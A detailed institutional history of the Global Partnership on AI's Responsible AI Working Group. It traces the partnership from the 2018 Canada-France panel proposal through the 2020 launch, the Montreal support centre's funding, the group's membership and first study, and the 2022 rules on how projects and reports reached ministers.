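# The Responsible AI Working Group of the Global Partnership on AI: founding, mandate and place in the partnership

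## From a proposed international panel to the launch of GPAI (2018 to June 2020)

The Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence (GPAI) brings together governments and independent experts to work on the responsible development and use of AI. Fourteen countries and the European Union launched it on 15 June 2020. They gave its practical work to four groups of experts from universities, companies, civil society and governments, one of which focused on responsible AI. Two support centres, in Montreal and Paris, provided the experts with staff and administration. The governments had their own office, the Secretariat, at the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a Paris-based organisation of mostly wealthy democracies. In July 2024 GPAI merged with the OECD's AI work, and the combined body kept the GPAI name.

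The partnership took two years to negotiate, and its planned role narrowed considerably in that time. Canada and France first wanted something closer to a scientific panel that would advise governments on AI policy. By the time the United States agreed to join, in May 2020, the plan was for a body that would run practical projects and leave policy-making to others. The Responsible AI Working Group took on this narrower role.

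### The International Panel on AI

Canada held the G7 presidency in 2018, and France held it in 2019. On 7 June 2018, just before the G7 summit in Charlevoix, Quebec, Prime Minister Justin Trudeau and President Emmanuel Macron announced a joint statement on AI. A press release from Trudeau's office, which the Montreal research institute Mila reprinted as *Signing of the Canada-France Statement on Artificial Intelligence*, described the central proposal, an international study group of experts from government, industry and civil society that was to become the global reference on AI. The news service Science|Business later reported that the two leaders modelled the group on the UN's Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), whose scientists assess published climate research for governments and do no new research for the panel.

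The proposal had a name and a draft mandate by December 2018, when Trudeau and the French digital minister, Mounir Mahjoubi, presented the "International Panel on Artificial Intelligence" at a G7 conference in Montreal. Under the mandate, which the Prime Minister of Canada published, the panel would write reports and assessments at its members' request "in order to guide AI policy development". It would also follow the AI work of the G7, the G20, the OECD and the United Nations, and look for gaps. The mandate listed eight themes as examples, including "Responsible AI and Human Rights", the subject the working group later took up.

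On 16 May 2019, after a meeting of G7 digital ministers in Paris, the Government of Canada's *Canada and France work with international community to support responsible use* (2019) announced a draft Declaration of ten shared values for participants, including human rights, transparency, accountability and the bridging of digital divides. Germany, Italy, India, Japan, the United Kingdom, New Zealand and the European Union had expressed interest. Together with Canada and France, this group included every G7 country except the United States. The two sponsors planned a formal launch at the G7 summit in Biarritz that August, but the launch took place almost ten months later, in June 2020.

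The French government's draft organisation sheet, *International Panel on Artificial Intelligence*, described how the panel would work. A yearly high-level meeting would set the strategic direction. Below it, a Steering Committee of states, industry, scientists and civil society would meet two or three times a year and oversee the panel together with the participating countries. The experts would carry out the work plan and meet once a year in plenary to produce a report. Participating countries would also "commit to consider and advance the observations and conclusions" of the panel. This political obligation went further than agreeing to receive a report, and a government worried about regulation might understandably object to it.

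### The American objections

The United States balked at joining. The Trump administration complained that too much focus on regulation would hamper American innovation, according to an Associated Press story published in the Daily Excelsior as *US joins G7 artificial intelligence group to counter China*. Bloomberg's *U.S. Will Join G-7 AI Pact, Citing Threat From China* (2020) gives a second reason, the fear that the new group would conflict with the OECD's framework for AI. Both objections reflected a general scepticism about multilateral agreements, which Michael Kratsios, the White House's chief technology officer, acknowledged.

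Kratsios announced the change of position in the last week of May 2020 and gave China as one reason. He accused Chinese companies of trying to shape international standards on facial recognition and surveillance at the United Nations. He argued that the pandemic had made the matter urgent, pointing to a Chinese software system that gave citizens colour-coded health scores and limited their movements accordingly. The United States also held the G7 presidency that year, and an opinion article in the Wall Street Journal, which the White House excerpted as *Artificial Intelligence Can Serve Democracy* (2020), presented the coming ministers' meeting as a chance to shape how AI developed.

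The other explanation concerned the partnership itself. Kratsios told the Associated Press that, after a year of negotiations, the Americans had made it clear that "it would not be a standard-setting or policy-making body". The documents support this claim, though Kratsios was defending a reversal and had reason to claim concessions. The founding members' statement of June 2020 drops the phrase about guiding policy development and contains no promise to advance the experts' conclusions. It refers instead to "cutting-edge research and applied activities", practical projects, and the policy leadership of the OECD. The drafts between the two versions are not public, so it is harder to establish who asked for which change.

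Some news outlets missed the narrower role. Science|Business reported in June 2020 that the new body would draw up guidelines on its four themes, and Bloomberg had expected it to make recommendations to companies and governments.

### The OECD AI Principles

What the members did share was a set of values that most of them had already accepted elsewhere. The OECD adopted its Recommendation on Artificial Intelligence in May 2019, the week after Canada and France published their draft Declaration. Forty-two countries signed up to it, according to Global Government Forum's *US abandons boycott of global AI partnership* (2020). The Recommendation holds five principles about values and a further five points of advice on national policy. In plain words, the value-based principles are:

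1. AI should benefit people and the planet, through inclusive growth, sustainable development and well-being.
2. Those who build and use AI should respect the rule of law, human rights and democratic values, including fairness and privacy.
3. They should be open about AI systems, so that people know when they are dealing with one and can understand and challenge its results.
4. AI systems should work reliably, securely and safely throughout their lifetime.
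5. The organisations and individuals who develop, deploy or operate AI systems should answer for their proper functioning.

The OECD's text appealed in 2020 mostly for diplomatic reasons. The United States had accepted it a year earlier, and *Data Sheet—Trump's Smart Move on Artificial Intelligence* (Pressman and Lashinsky, 2019) noted at the time that this was a rare case of the Trump administration agreeing with other countries. American resistance to the panel was therefore directed at a second body with its own declaration and possibly its own rules, rather than at statements about human rights or transparency. Building GPAI on the OECD's text removed the risk of two competing frameworks and spared the founders from renegotiating values they had, in effect, just agreed on.

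According to Brookings' *A new institution for governing AI?* (2024), a commentary on GPAI's history, the United States suggested the OECD principles as the foundation. That fits the objection Bloomberg reported. The launch statement does not include the draft Declaration's ten values as a list. India and Singapore, which are not OECD members, endorsed the OECD's text by signing the statement.

### When and why the name changed

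The name "Global Partnership on AI" was in official use nine months before the United States joined in May 2020. This contradicts the same Brookings commentary's claim that American membership "led to a name change" from International Panel to Global Partnership because the Trump administration wanted no association with the IPCC and climate change. In the G7's *Biarritz Strategy for an Open, Free and Secure Digital Transformation* (2019), dated 26 August 2019, the leaders acknowledged "the Global Partnership on AI, an initiative proposed by Canada and France". Innovation, Sciences et Développement économique Canada's *Le gouvernement du Canada et le gouvernement du Québec annoncent la création* (2019), dated 6 September, used the French version of the new name and gave the partnership's former name as the "Groupe international d'experts en intelligence artificielle".

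So membership cannot have caused the change of name, but American objections might have. The United States was at the Biarritz summit, the two sponsors wanted it to join, and dropping a name that recalled the climate panel would have been an easy concession. The old French name recalled the panel even more strongly than the English one, since the IPCC is called a "Groupe d'experts intergouvernemental" in French. The Canadian ministry gave no reason for the new name, so this is a guess, though a reasonable one.

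Brookings also dates the Canadian G7 presidency to 2017 and the French one to 2018, each a year too early. Italy presided in 2017. The error matters a little because it dates the proposal to before Canada or France had made it.

Sources also disagree on the founding date. Byrd (2020), in *2019 G7 Biarritz Summit Final Compliance Report*, credits Trudeau and Macron with establishing GPAI at Biarritz on 26 August 2019, while Global Government Forum dates the formal launch to 28 May 2020. In August 2019 the G7 leaders took note of an initiative, and in May 2020 G7 science and technology ministers, meeting online, agreed to launch it. GPAI's own documents support 15 June 2020, when the founding members together announced the launch.

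### The launch statement and the structure

The fifteen founders were the European Union, the seven G7 countries (the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, France, Germany, Italy and Japan) and seven others (Australia, India, Mexico, New Zealand, Singapore, Slovenia and South Korea). In the *Joint Statement from founding members of the Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence* (2020), they committed to supporting AI that is consistent with human rights and democratic values "as elaborated in the OECD Recommendation on AI", and to "bridge the gap between theory and practice". They named four themes: responsible AI, data governance, the future of work, and innovation and commercialisation. In the short term, the experts would also study how AI could help respond to COVID-19.

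At the launch, the European Union had yet to complete its formal accession and the arrangements for the Secretariat were in their final stages, according to footnotes to the statement. The OECD (2020) expected to settle the arrangements within days.

The structure at launch followed the 2019 draft closely:

| Function | Draft for the International Panel, 2019 | GPAI, 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Direction by governments | Annual High-Level Meeting | Council, including ministers |
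| Oversight of the work | Steering Committee | Steering Committee |
| Yearly meeting of all experts | Multistakeholder Experts Group Plenary | The same, with the first meeting due in December 2020 |
| Working groups | Three examples: governance, innovation, development | Responsible AI; data governance; future of work; innovation and commercialisation |
| Administration | Secretariat | Secretariat at the OECD |
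| Support for the experts' projects | No separate body | Centres of Expertise in Montreal and Paris |

The Council, which represented the member governments, was at the top. Below it were the Steering Committee, where government representatives sat with experts, then the experts' plenary, and then the four working groups. GPAI's *General Introduction*, a presentation from November 2020, includes an organisation chart with the same bodies plus a subgroup on AI and pandemic responses. The founders kept the governments' side separate from the experts' side. The Secretariat served the Council and the Steering Committee, while the two centres gave administrative and research support to the experts' projects. Detailed rules on who approved what followed in 2022.

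The centres were the main addition to the 2019 draft, and they divided the themes between the two countries that had proposed the partnership. The Montreal centre supported work on responsible AI and data governance, while the Paris centre, at Inria, the French national research institute for computer science, supported work on the future of work and on innovation and commercialisation. Macron had announced the arrangement at a forum in Paris in October 2019, according to the French Chamber of Commerce in Singapore's *Launch of the Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence by 15 Founding Members*. The responsible AI group's staff, and much of their funding, would therefore come from Montreal.

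### CEIMIA and its money

The first funding for Montreal's centre came before Canada and France had proposed anything. On 21 March 2018, eleven weeks before the Canada-France statement, the Quebec government authorised a grant of up to C$5 million to Montréal International, a non-profit organisation that works to attract international bodies to the city. According to the decree (Gazette officielle du Québec, 2018), the grant was for creating a "world organisation of artificial intelligence" with its seat in Montreal, where members could develop a consensus on the norms and practices for the field. Washington would later rule out a norm-setting forum of this kind. Montreal instead became home to one of the partnership's two support centres, while the Secretariat was based in Paris.

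On 6 September 2019, Navdeep Bains, the federal innovation minister, and Nadine Girault, Quebec's minister of international relations, announced the centre, with up to C$10 million in federal money over five years once it opened. Quebec's C$5 million grant brought the total to C$15 million, which is sometimes wrongly reported as a single federal commitment to GPAI, as in Science|Business. The federal share was not reserved entirely for the centre, since the launch release of June 2020, which Mila reposted as *The Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence officially launched*, listed the C$10 million as funding for the centre "and GPAI".

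The centre would staff an international expert group on responsible AI, and the ministers also gave it domestic duties in industrial policy. It was to analyse ways to strengthen Canada's capacity to commercialise and adopt AI, and to support the federal government's Advisory Council on Artificial Intelligence.

Quebec wanted a say in GPAI in return for its funding. Foreign affairs in Canada are largely a federal matter, and a province has no seat of its own in a partnership of governments, so Ottawa and Quebec agreed on a memorandum of understanding. The Quebec cabinet approved it on 11 September 2019, five days after the announcement. Its stated purpose was to establish Quebec's role within Canada's work in GPAI, and a separate administrative arrangement covered costs and the number of Quebec representatives on GPAI's various bodies (Gazette officielle du Québec, 2019). The two governments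 modelled the memorandum on their agreement about UNESCO, under which Quebec has a representative in the Canadian delegation. The memorandum, which Bains and Girault made public at the launch in June 2020, allowed Quebec to put forward scientific perspectives and recommend experts for the working groups.

Girault announced that the centre was in operation from 15 June 2020, in Innovation, Sciences et Développement économique Canada's *Les gouvernements du Canada et du Québec et la communauté internationale s'unissent* (2020). The centre is known by its French abbreviation, CEIMIA, though English documents from that year use ICEMAI. Much of the setup was still to be done. On 9 July, Montréal International's *Official launch of the International Centre of Expertise in Montréal* (2020) introduced Jacques Rajotte, a lawyer and senior executive with more than fifteen years in international development,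 as interim executive director and gave 13 July as the date of the first board meeting. The other five board members came from the Quebec ministry of international relations, the federal innovation ministry, Montréal International, a Quebec observatory on the social effects of AI, and the Montreal company Element AI, and no GPAI member other than Canada had a seat.

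## The group's members, mandate and first study (July to December 2020)

The working group first met on 31 July 2020, eighteen days after the date set for CEIMIA's first board meeting. GPAI's first summit was due in December, so the members had about four months to agree on a mandate and produce something to present.

### Co-chairs and members

Canada and France chose the two co-chairs. Yoshua Bengio, the founder and scientific director of Mila, had shared the 2018 Turing Award in computer science. Raja Chatila directed a laboratory on human-machine interaction at Sorbonne University in Paris. Bengio and Chatila wrote in *An introduction to the Global Partnership on AI’s work on Responsible AI* that they "accepted without hesitation" when the two governments invited them. Tennison, a co-chair of the data governance group, wrote in *An introduction to the Global Partnership on AI’s work on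 data governance* that the request to serve came from the UK government. Governments therefore picked some of the first leaders of groups that were meant to work independently of them. GPAI's *Terms of Reference* (2022) later had each group elect its own co-chairs for one-year terms.

The other experts had been designated by a founding member of GPAI or recommended by UNESCO, the UN's agency for education, science and culture. They acted "with full independence", according to GPAI's *Responsible Development, Use and Governance of AI Working Group Report* (2020), which presents its contents as the experts' personal opinions. By early 2022 experts could also nominate themselves.

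On 30 November 2020 the group had 30 members in 17 countries. Fourteen worked in technical fields such as machine learning, and sixteen in other fields, including philosophy, economics, anthropology and journalism. Women made up 40% of the group. Of all members, 63% were academics, 17% came from companies, 13% from non-profits and 7% from the public sector. The five company members included Jack Clark, then at OpenAI, Pushmeet Kohli of DeepMind and Francesca Rossi of IBM. Bengio and Chatila mentioned 32 experts in their September announcement but listed the same 30 names.

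The members wanted more colleagues from the Global South. Argentina, India and Mexico had five experts between them, and no member was based in Africa. GPAI's *Responsible AI Working Group Report* (2022) repeats this wish in almost the same words, although the group had by then grown to 64 experts in 25 countries.

### The mandate and the OECD AI Principles

At the July meeting, the members agreed on a mandate to "foster and contribute to the responsible development, use and governance" of AI designed around people, "in congruence with the UN Sustainable Development Goals". The UN's member states adopted these seventeen goals for 2030 in 2015, on subjects such as poverty, health, education and climate. The group kept the mandate's wording in its 2021 and 2022 reports.

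The mandate's wording gave the group no power to require anything of anyone. Its scope was very broad, though, covering how people build, use and govern AI. A group of volunteers could work on only a small part of that, and the mandate gave little help in choosing which part.

The mandate does not mention the OECD AI Principles. It does refer to the Sustainable Development Goals, as do GPAI's overall mission and the data governance group's mandate. The goals name problems that AI might help to solve, while the Principles describe how AI systems and the people responsible for them should behave, whatever the problem. A system that predicts crop failures might serve the goal on hunger and still violate the principle on transparency, for example if a bank used it to refuse loans and farmers could not find out why.

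The Principles still bound the group through GPAI's founding statement and rules. The 2022 Terms of Reference reproduce the Principles word for word in an annex and require every expert to commit to the values in them. GPAI could stop inviting an expert who acted against those values.

The same rules contain the limit that Michael Kratsios had described when the United States joined. GPAI works on applying AI and implementing the Principles "rather than on developing high-level AI norms or policy", and it stays out of national defence. Under the rules, the working groups can make practical recommendations, and projects are meant to help inform members' policy-making. So an expert group could advise a government on how to put the transparency principle into practice, but not draft a new principle.

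This limit helped separate GPAI from the OECD, but their work still overlapped a good deal. The OECD's own Network of Experts on AI had a working group that collected ways of implementing the five value-based principles, such as codes of conduct, standards, certification and software tools. Bengio and Chatila's plans for their group also included tools, certification and audits. To avoid duplication, the group said it would coordinate closely with the OECD's experts. Its seven observers included Karine Perset of the OECD and Adam Murray of the OECD's expert network. The 2022 rules gave the OECD a standing invitation to take part in every working group.

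These arrangements kept both organisations informed but did not divide the subject between them. Tennison saw their closeness as an advantage because it gave GPAI's experts a chance to influence the OECD's policy recommendations.

### The first study

The group's first product was *Areas for Future Action in Responsible AI* (2020), a survey of existing work. The Future Society, a non-profit research organisation, carried it out under contract. The members had agreed on the idea at their second meeting, on 25 August. They wanted to find gaps that GPAI could fill without repeating others' work. The Future Society was to catalogue existing initiatives, analyse the promising ones and recommend new ones.

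In September the group published a call for bids on the OECD's website, with a deadline of 20 September. Nine bids arrived. A committee of nine volunteers from the group, including Chatila, evaluated them in two rounds and chose The Future Society on 28 September.

The Future Society had eight weeks to produce the report. It presented its plan to the full group on 5 October and a first draft on 27 October, then held three discussion sessions in different time zones. The volunteers met with The Future Society four times between the first presentation and the near-final version of 16 November, and the online drafts received more than 400 comments. The finished report went to CEIMIA on 23 November.

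CEIMIA's role was practical. Jacques Rajotte and his team had helped to form the group, and Rajotte was the contact for questions about its work, at a Gmail address, which reflects how new the centre was. The Future Society credits four people as the group's CEIMIA secretariat. The experts decided what to study, chose the contractor and supervised it. The 2022 rules divide the work similarly: support centres plan meetings, administer project money and sign contracts with outside firms, while the experts run the projects.

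The choice of contractor was awkward because Nicolas Miailhe, The Future Society's research director for the study, was also a member of the data governance group, which CEIMIA supported as well. GPAI's account of the tender does not mention the connection. Miailhe was not one of the nine volunteers who chose the contractor, and there is no sign that the connection affected their decision. The 2022 rules later required experts to withdraw from decisions in which they had an interest.

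#### How the study chose its thirty initiatives

The Future Society began with published inventories of AI ethics guidelines and added initiatives from its own files, from new research and from members' suggestions. By 11 November the catalogue held 214 entries, which ranged from laws and standards to conferences and software tools. The team then narrowed them down in three steps:

1. It scored every initiative from 0 to 5 on its potential to contribute to GPAI's objectives, and again on diversity and inclusiveness. Initiatives with at least 7 points out of 10 stayed in, which left 64.
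2. It scored those 64 on the same two criteria in more detail, and on two new ones. The first was effectiveness, including alignment with the Sustainable Development Goals and the OECD AI Principles, and the second was maturity and potential for adoption. The 35 initiatives with more than 15 points out of 20 stayed in.
3. It removed five that were too similar to a higher-scoring initiative, which left 30.

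The OECD AI Principles therefore entered the study as one of 23 indicators.

Most of the eliminated initiatives were cut in the first step, which was also the roughest. The correlation between the first and second scores was only 0.36, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 means no relationship. The Future Society took this as support for the first scores, but the support is weak because both rounds used two of the same criteria. However, only initiatives that passed the first step received a second score, and leaving out low scorers tends to reduce a correlation.

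The shortlist also included several initiatives from organisations with people in the group. One was IBM's software for explaining AI models, and IBM's Rossi was among the nine volunteers who advised on the method. Another was a review by the UK's Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation, the organisation of another member, Roger Taylor. The OECD, UNESCO and a non-profit called AI Commons each had an observer in the group and an initiative on the list. Some overlap was likely, because governments had picked well-known people from well-known organisations. The overlap is still a good reason to treat the thirty as a sample of established work rather than a ranking of the best.

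The catalogue had the same geographical gap as the group. More than 58% of the initiatives came from Europe and North America, and 1.4% came from Africa. The Future Society acknowledged that the backgrounds of its team and the group's members had probably influenced which regions were missing, and that the team's languages and the tight deadline had also limited the search.

#### The recommendations

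The study criticised many of the initiatives for being too broad, for having no clear way to measure progress and for failing to collect views from a representative range of people. It proposed four areas for action and nine recommendations, which the group took up unevenly:

| Area for action | Recommendations | The group's response, November 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Pressing global issues | 1. A regular process for choosing priorities; 2. Committees on specific issues | Four committees |
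| Initiatives designed for impact | 3. Shared definitions and measurements; 4. A method for assessing impact | Not among the areas it called "especially pertinent" |
| A stronger field | 5. A committee on governance; 6. Coordination between initiatives; 7. Training for policy-makers | A fifth committee |
| Diversity and inclusion | 8. Good practices; 9. Partnerships to gather views from under-represented groups | Work in the medium and long term |

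The group gave no reason for passing over the second area. That area contained the most ambitious of the nine proposals, an international agreement among GPAI governments on how to define and measure responsible AI. Such an agreement would have come very close to setting norms. The proposal also risked the duplication that the group wanted to avoid, because the OECD was working on its own classification of AI systems, as The Future Society pointed out. Either concern could explain the omission, as could a lack of time.

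### The five committees

The group decided to create five internal committees. Four dealt with particular subjects, each linked to a Sustainable Development Goal, and the fifth dealt with governance questions that the others had in common:

- **Drug discovery and open science** would look at how to use AI to find medicines that public health needs, such as new antibiotics, and how to license them on terms that favour poorer countries.
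- **Climate change** would look at using AI against climate change and at reducing the environmental cost of AI itself.
- **AI and education** would define joint projects on teaching, learning and fair access to AI in schools.
- **Governance and transparency of social media** would look at manipulation in advertising and on social media, and later at tools for detecting fake news.
- **Issues about and means of governance** would work on certification, assessment and audits of AI systems.

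The study seems to have supplied detail and arguments for committees that the group was already planning. The co-chairs raised the idea of committees on 5 October, at the meeting where The Future Society presented its plan and three weeks before there was a draft. They invited members to sign up on 8 November, two weeks before the final report. The Future Society itself presents the four subject committees as priorities that the group had identified.

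The plans also show how difficult it was to avoid norms. The social media committee was to draw up "principles and tools" to separate acceptable from unacceptable manipulation, and such principles are norms even if no government has to follow them. The subjects of the climate, drug discovery and social media committees later became projects.

### The data governance and pandemic groups

The working group shared its support centre with the data governance group, and the two expected to cooperate on projects that depended on data. GPAI's *Data Governance Working Group Report* (2020) lists 27 experts in that group, about as many as in the responsible AI group. The data governance group also hired an outside contractor for its first study, through a public tender for which Rajotte was the contact. The co-chairs of all the groups met on 16 October to compare progress and look for shared work,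 and again on 27 November, just before the summit.

The working group's closest relationship was with the subgroup on AI and pandemic response, which it formed in July 2020 at the invitation of the Task Force that was setting up GPAI. One co-chair, Alice Oh of the Korean university KAIST, belonged to the working group, while the other, Paul Suetens of KU Leuven in Belgium, did not. According to GPAI's *AI & Pandemic Response Sub-Working Group Report* (2020), the subgroup had 21 members, only six of them women, and most members were technical specialists who used AI on medical problems.

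The subgroup reported to the working group but ran its own study in the same way. It received five bids and on 5 October also chose The Future Society, which was then preparing two reports for the same summit. When the second report arrived on 23 November, the subgroup asked its members to rate the recommendations from 1 to 5, and about 60% of the members replied. The best-supported proposals were a global framework for governing health data, public education about tools such as contact-tracing apps, and direct support for projects that could bring quick relief.

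Kim McGrail of the University of British Columbia, a member of the data governance group, observed the subgroup's work and linked the two groups. Five of the subgroup's members also agreed to join the working group's committee on drug discovery, which made it hard to keep the two bodies' work apart. In 2021 Oh and Bengio led a joint project on drug discovery, with help from data governance experts, as GPAI's *AI and Pandemic Response Working Group* (2021) describes. The subgroup's other project examined 66 AI systems for use in pandemics and picked 11 as candidates for partnerships.

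In February 2022 the subgroup merged into the working group, which took over its projects and, from March, its experts. The merger accounts for part of the growth to 64 members. The working group kept its mandate, which was already broad enough to cover pandemics.

### The Montreal summit

GPAI held its first summit on 3 and 4 December 2020. CEIMIA organised the Montreal event, which took place online because of the pandemic. More than 200 experts took part, along with 14 ministers or officials of similar rank from nine countries, according to Canadian Manufacturing's *Canada concludes plenary of the Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence (GPAI)* (2020). The working group had planned to present its results and hold an open workshop on its next projects. Chaire santé's *Catherine Régis at GPAI* (2020) announced that two of the group's members, Catherine Régis and Wanda Muñoz, were due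 to speak on a panel about AI in education.

The summit also put into practice parts of GPAI's structure that had existed mainly on paper. Canada began its year as chair of the Council. Macron welcomed Italy, Japan and the United States to the Steering Committee, where they joined France, Canada and six non-governmental experts (Macron, 2020, *Remarks by President of France Emmanuel Macron*). Joanna Shields, who chaired the experts' plenary and belonged to the pandemic subgroup, told the delegates in a speech that the OECD's values were "our foundation" (Shields, 2020, *Why This Matters*).

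Brazil, the Netherlands, Poland and Spain joined GPAI on 4 December, according to Gov.pl's *Poland joins the Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence*. Brazil, Poland and Spain had no experts in the working group at the time, but all three had them by November 2022.

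## How projects were chosen and how reports reached ministers (2021 to 2023)

In 2021 the working group had to turn its five committees into projects that volunteers could finish. GPAI expected each expert to give six to eight hours a month, according to its *Frequently Asked Questions* (2021). Member governments had a say in what the experts worked on, and by the end of 2022 GPAI had set out their role in detailed rules, which gave governments control over which projects went ahead but left the conclusions to the experts.

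### From five committees to three projects

The group met regularly in 2021 to discuss its priorities, its co-chairs wrote in *GPAI’s Responsible AI Working Group work in 2021*. After talks with the Steering Committee and the Council, it settled on two projects, which GPAI describes in the group's 2021 report. One was a strategy for using AI responsibly on climate change and biodiversity. The other was on how governments could study the effects of recommender systems, the software that selects what each social media user sees. The drug discovery committee's idea became a third project, which the group shared with the pandemic subgroup.

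The committees on education and governance got no project that year. The co-chairs explained only that "prioritisation is hard". The plan for 2023 covered both subjects. The Future of Work group took on a project about AI in education, and the responsible AI group proposed one on testing AI systems before governments buy them.

The Council chose its own priorities on 30 June 2021: climate change, health and life sciences, and the effect of AI on human rights, including gender equality. The Government of Canada's *Minister Champagne presents Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence priorities for 2021* (2020) gives the year of the meeting as 2020. This is a misprint, because GPAI was two weeks old on 30 June 2020 and the release refers to Canada's 2021 budget.

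At the same meeting, experts presented the projects they would carry out that year, including the one on drug discovery. So the projects and the priorities developed at the same time, and the experts may have influenced the Council as much as it influenced them. The environment and drug discovery projects fitted the priorities easily. The social media project fitted them less closely, and GPAI later counted it under human rights.

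### The plan for 2023

The order was clearer in 2022, when the experts started from the Council's three priorities. The group held a workshop in February, wrote proposals in March and discussed them on 6 April, according to the timeline in its 2022 report. It submitted its part of the 2023 Work Plan on 29 April, almost seven months before the Tokyo summit at which the Council was to approve it.

The group grew from 35 experts in November 2021 to 64 a year later. Catherine Régis, a law professor at the University of Montréal, had replaced Yoshua Bengio as co-chair, though Bengio still co-led the drug discovery project. A coordinator from CEIMIA spent part of the summer meeting members individually to hear their views on the projects and GPAI's structure. The November 2023 membership list has 44 names, including one person who worked in Senegal. The group had started with nobody based in Africa.

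For 2023 the group proposed to continue its environment and social media projects and to start three new ones:

- a study of practices that improve gender equality and diversity in AI;
- a "sandbox", or controlled test environment, for governments buying AI systems;
- a challenge and fund to help responsible AI systems into wider use.

A sixth project, on pandemic resilience, continued into 2023 to finish its technical work. GPAI's *Multistakeholder Expert Group Annual Report* (2023) lists it among that year's projects but omits the sandbox, although the experts' chair, Inma Martinez, mentions work on sandboxes in her introduction. Drug discovery was no longer in the plan.

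The Steering Committee recommended the 2022 projects and the Council approved them on six criteria, which GPAI's *Multistakeholder Experts Group Plenary Annual Report* lists. A project had to be practical, fit GPAI's principles and mandate, respond to the Council's priorities, and be "collaborative, scalable and ambitious". The last criterion favoured completing existing projects if resources allowed. Most of these criteria were too loose to exclude many proposals. The Council's priorities, though also broad, were probably the only real constraint. In the annual report, the experts assessed their own projects against several of the criteria, and all four of the group's projects passed.

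### The rules of November 2022

On 22 November 2022 the Council approved new Terms of Reference in Tokyo. They divided the Council's work between a Ministerial Council, which met once a year, and an Executive Council of officials, which met three times. Under the rules, as GPAI published them, a project went through five steps:

1. The country next in line to chair the Council proposed themes for the following year, drawing on suggestions from the experts. The Executive Council discussed them and ministers approved them.
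2. Each working group proposed projects to the Steering Committee.
3. The Steering Committee assembled the proposals into a Work Plan. If it wanted to change one, it had to consult the working group first.
4. The Executive Council approved the Work Plan and, with it, the projects.
5. The working group chose at least three experts to lead each project. All of them had to approve the result.

Council decisions needed a two-thirds majority, but members voted only if at least one of them objected.

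The first step gave the incoming chair a good deal of influence. Japan, which chaired GPAI in 2023, wanted to promote a "resilient society", and by November this had become a fourth priority alongside the original three. In December 2023, with India about to take over as chair, ministers added sustainable agriculture.

The last step set a stricter standard for some projects. In 2022 the social media and drug discovery projects had only two co-leads each. Because the decision had to be unanimous, any project lead could also block a report that the other leads wanted to publish.

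GPAI's *Frequently Asked Questions*, updated in November 2021, shows how the earlier arrangements differed:

| Matter | Before the revision | From November 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Council | Ministers or deputy ministers | Ministers once a year, officials three times |
| Steering Committee | Five government and six non-government members | Six government members and six experts |
| Topics | Council and Steering Committee directed them, with input from experts | Incoming chair proposed themes; ministers approved them |
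| Work Plan | Steering Committee drafted it; Council approved projects | Steering Committee drafted it; Executive Council approved it |
| New working groups | Steering Committee set them up | Executive Council set them up on the Steering Committee's proposal |
| Applications to join GPAI | Steering Committee assessed them | Executive Council assessed them |

Under the revision, the experts lost their majority of one on the Steering Committee, and government officials took over several of its tasks. Officials, who met three times a year, could also follow projects more closely than ministers, who met only once a year.

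### CEIMIA's duties and the single-member veto

The 2022 rules defined a support centre's job as "operational and administrative assistance" to the experts. CEIMIA and its Paris counterpart arranged meetings, handled money and contracts, and kept and reported on the project budgets. They also ran the elections for the experts' chair and for the experts' seats on the Steering Committee. The centres had to check on the experts as well, working with the Secretariat to look for conflicts of interest and make sure that work with outside partners still matched the proposal governments had approved. The Executive Council could give the centres direction.

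In practice, CEIMIA staff were sometimes involved in the content of projects. For example, Lama Saouma, a CEIMIA project manager, was among the invited specialists on the social media project in 2022.

The strictest rule applied to outside partners that wanted to give a project money or other significant support through a support centre. The centre had to inform the Executive Council and the Steering Committee beforehand, and a single member's objection was enough to stop the collaboration. The rules did not define "significant" or require an objecting member to give a reason.

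This rule gave each government a strong power, considering that the Council needed only a two-thirds vote to admit a new member. The working group needed partners. Its experts received no pay from GPAI, and in 2022 the environment project alone worked with the WWF, KPMG, Oxford University, Saint Joseph University and the Centre for AI and Climate. Although one government could not stop a project under this rule, it could deprive the project of the partner that made it feasible.

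### Generative AI and the plan for 2024

The long planning cycle left the 2023 Work Plan without a project devoted to generative AI. OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, eight days after the Tokyo meeting.

According to Martinez, the American members asked for a quick analysis. Martinez and the support centres organised a "town hall", an open meeting of experts and governments, on 15 May 2023. The meeting led to a proposal for a project on the safety of generative AI, the first project to involve all four working groups.

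A two-day workshop in Montreal that September gave governments another way to take part in choosing projects. Eighty people from 18 countries proposed 44 ideas. The organisers had planned a session on climate change but cancelled it because too few participants were interested, even though the subject had been a Council priority since 2021.

The experts then put forward 25 projects for 2024, 13 continuing and 12 new. The responsible AI group had four continuing projects and a new one on digital systems for communities, and shared another with the data governance group. The new proposals needed more than the base funding that Canada and France provided, so a place in the Work Plan did not guarantee that a project would start. Governments could "adopt" the new proposals, and the Steering Committee and Executive Council had agreed on a faster approval procedure for this purpose.

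### The route of a report

Governments had less control over reports than over projects. Under the 2022 rules, a working group sent drafts or progress reports to the Steering Committee and the Executive Council, which could comment on them. The project leads approved the final text and did not need the approval of either body. Each report had to name the experts who had approved it and explain what any outsiders had contributed.

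The Multistakeholder Expert Group, made up of all GPAI experts, reviewed the reports before they went to the Council. It also produced an annual report on the work of the four groups. An editorial committee led the drafting and included the experts' chair, the experts on the Steering Committee and the working groups' co-chairs. The Ministerial Council would "welcome and discuss" the annual report and the groups' results, and could issue public statements or recommendations based on them "when appropriate".

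Each report also needed a disclaimer saying whose views it contained and that GPAI was a separate entity from the OECD. Readers could easily confuse the two because they had close ties. The OECD's web page *Working Group on Responsible AI* still says that GPAI and OECD members did not approve the archived reports that experts planned before the 2024 merger.

The disclaimers allowed governments to let a report appear without agreeing with it, and allowed the experts to write things that governments would not have signed. In the annual report for 2022, Joanna Shields, then the experts' chair, wrote that GPAI's role to "set the standards for using this rapidly-developing technology" had never been more important, but at the same summit the Council approved rules that kept GPAI out of work on high-level norms.

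### What the ministers said

The experts made twelve recommendations to governments in their 2022 annual report. The first asked members to consider adopting projects from the 2023 Work Plan, by joining a project's steering group or supporting its later stages. Two others came from the responsible AI group. It wanted governments to launch "Grand Challenges", contests for responsible uses of AI, with funding that could range from 250,000 to several million (the experts gave no currency). It also wanted tools to measure how AI affected progress towards the Sustainable Development Goals.

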